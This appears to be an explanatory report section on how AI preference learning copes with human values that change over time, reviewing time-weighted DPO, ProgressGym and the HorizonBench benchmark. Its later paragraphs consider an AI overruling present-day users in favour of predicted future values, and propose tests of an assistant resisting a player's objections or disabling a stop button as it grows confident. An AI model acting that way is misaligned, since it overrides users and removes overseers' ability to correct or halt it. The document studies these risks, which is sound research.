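Developers can keep collecting ratings, but this may have little effect at first. In the online version of RLHF described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers gather new comparisons in every round and refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Suppose people who used to prefer long answers came to prefer short ones just as strongly. If every comparison counted equally, the fitted reward would adjust as slowly as the kitchen machine did when the woman gave up coffee.

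Standard methods treat disagreement between old and new ratings as labelling errors. *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives older comparisons less weight in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In several experiments, each comparison lost 5% of its weight with every time step. If preferences changed after 80 of 100 time steps, each with the same number of comparisons, this weighting would raise the new comparisons' share of the total weight from 20% to about 65%.

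The researchers tested their method on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model. In one test, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method predicted the latest preferences in more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Its advantage reached about 20 percentage points when most preferences flipped shortly before the end. The method matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change. Simply adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

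Allowing for change weakens the theoretical guarantee. With n comparisons, the method's guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) in standard guarantees for fixed rewards. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than four.

In these experiments, the researchers blended survey answers from two countries or switched between automated raters, but didn't follow anyone whose preferences changed. The method also produces a model that stays fixed once people start using it. The paper compares this partly to Carroll and colleagues' initial reward, because future users will have a model aligned to their past preferences. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar idea to long conversations, training the model to give less weight to a user's earlier statements when her situation has changed.

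New ratings may not change a model's values much. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that three common kinds of preference training barely changed the stances a model had learned from earlier training on example answers. But the study used two popular general-purpose datasets, and ratings collected to express new values might have a larger effect.

### Nine centuries of values

Changes in a whole society's values are harder to test because they can take generations. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses historical texts to study them. The researchers trained two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using texts from that century, and these 18 models stand in for the people of their time. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers based on its answers to moral questions.

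They set three tasks for AI training methods:

- In PG-Follow, the AI receives preferences from each century in turn and has to match that century's values.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same preferences but scores better for being close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers also help to train the simulated people, and the score depends on how far their values progress towards those of later centuries.

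Retraining the AI every century did about as well as forecasting. With DPO, retraining scored 7.03 on PG-Follow and 31.7 on PG-Predict, compared with 6.68 and 30.1 for a method that extended past trends two centuries ahead. The forecasting method scored higher on PG-Coevolve, 39.0 to 36.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Their simulated people reflect historical values only to a limited extent, and the texts are almost all in English.

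PG-Predict's target is contestable. It rewards an AI for serving what people will come to want, so an AI that did well could be willing to overrule the people of its own century. PG-Follow comes closer to testing openness to value change, but it gives the AI every century's preferences as training data. It therefore can't show whether the AI would ask for those preferences, or accept them, if it were already sure what people wanted.

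### Users who have changed

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could notice a change in its user's preferences without retraining. But language models can have difficulty even with preferences that stay the same. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) found that models from early 2025 or before followed users' preferences less than 10% of the time after ten turns unless a prompt explicitly told them to. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) still found that capable models did much worse when conversations were longer and users were less explicit.

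Newer tests include changes in users' preferences. *EvoArena* (2026) changes a simulated user's preference up to five times, for reasons such as new experiences or routines, and tests whether an assistant can identify the current one. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) also tests changes that users never state. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. She mentions the job but not the new preference, and the assistant has to choose the reply that suits her.

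*HorizonBench* has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Every question has five answer options, so guessing would score 20%. Among 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, which is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

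All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly, so most errors must have had other causes.

Li and colleagues also tried two newer models on 200 of the questions:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
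|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon when the user stated the change in one added sentence instead of only hinting at it. Using a standard keyword search to find relevant passages in the history lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%, because a conversation about a new job may not mention the preference that the job changed.

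It is less clear whether the models should have inferred the changes. Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned, such as new experiences. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in at least two of the six preferences that the person had thought might be affected. So after most such events, the old preference is still the best guess, though the assistant should be less sure of it. The best reply may be a question, but the test doesn't allow the assistant to ask one.

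This excuses only some of the errors. When three people read a user's old preference and her conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions. Many histories also contain later hints of the new preference. But training an assistant to do well on this test might make it infer too much from a user's new job.

### A confident assistant and an unexpected objection

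These benchmarks measure whether an assistant correctly estimates what its user wants. The argument about deference concerns what the assistant does when it is confident in an estimate that may be wrong. Even a perfect score on *HorizonBench* wouldn't show that an assistant would stop when its user objected, and an assistant that got most of the questions wrong could still do little harm if it asked before doing anything important.

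Laidlaw and colleagues' building game would be a good way to test this. A researcher could wait until the assistant was almost certain about a wall, give the player a new plan without telling the assistant, and count how many blocks the assistant put back after the player removed them. Training a second assistant on games in which the plan changes would show how much of the first assistant's resistance came from the assumption that θ is fixed. The researcher could also add a stop button that players sometimes press by mistake, and give the assistant a way to disable it. The off-switch game predicts that the assistant will become more likely to disable the button as it grows more certain of the plan.

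A similar test for language models would need an action that is hard to undo. Suppose an assistant has ordered coffee for a user every week for a year and must now decide whether to renew a two-year contract. The user has just mentioned joining a community but has said nothing about coffee. The test would record whether the assistant asks her before it signs, and whether it stops if she objects without giving a reason.
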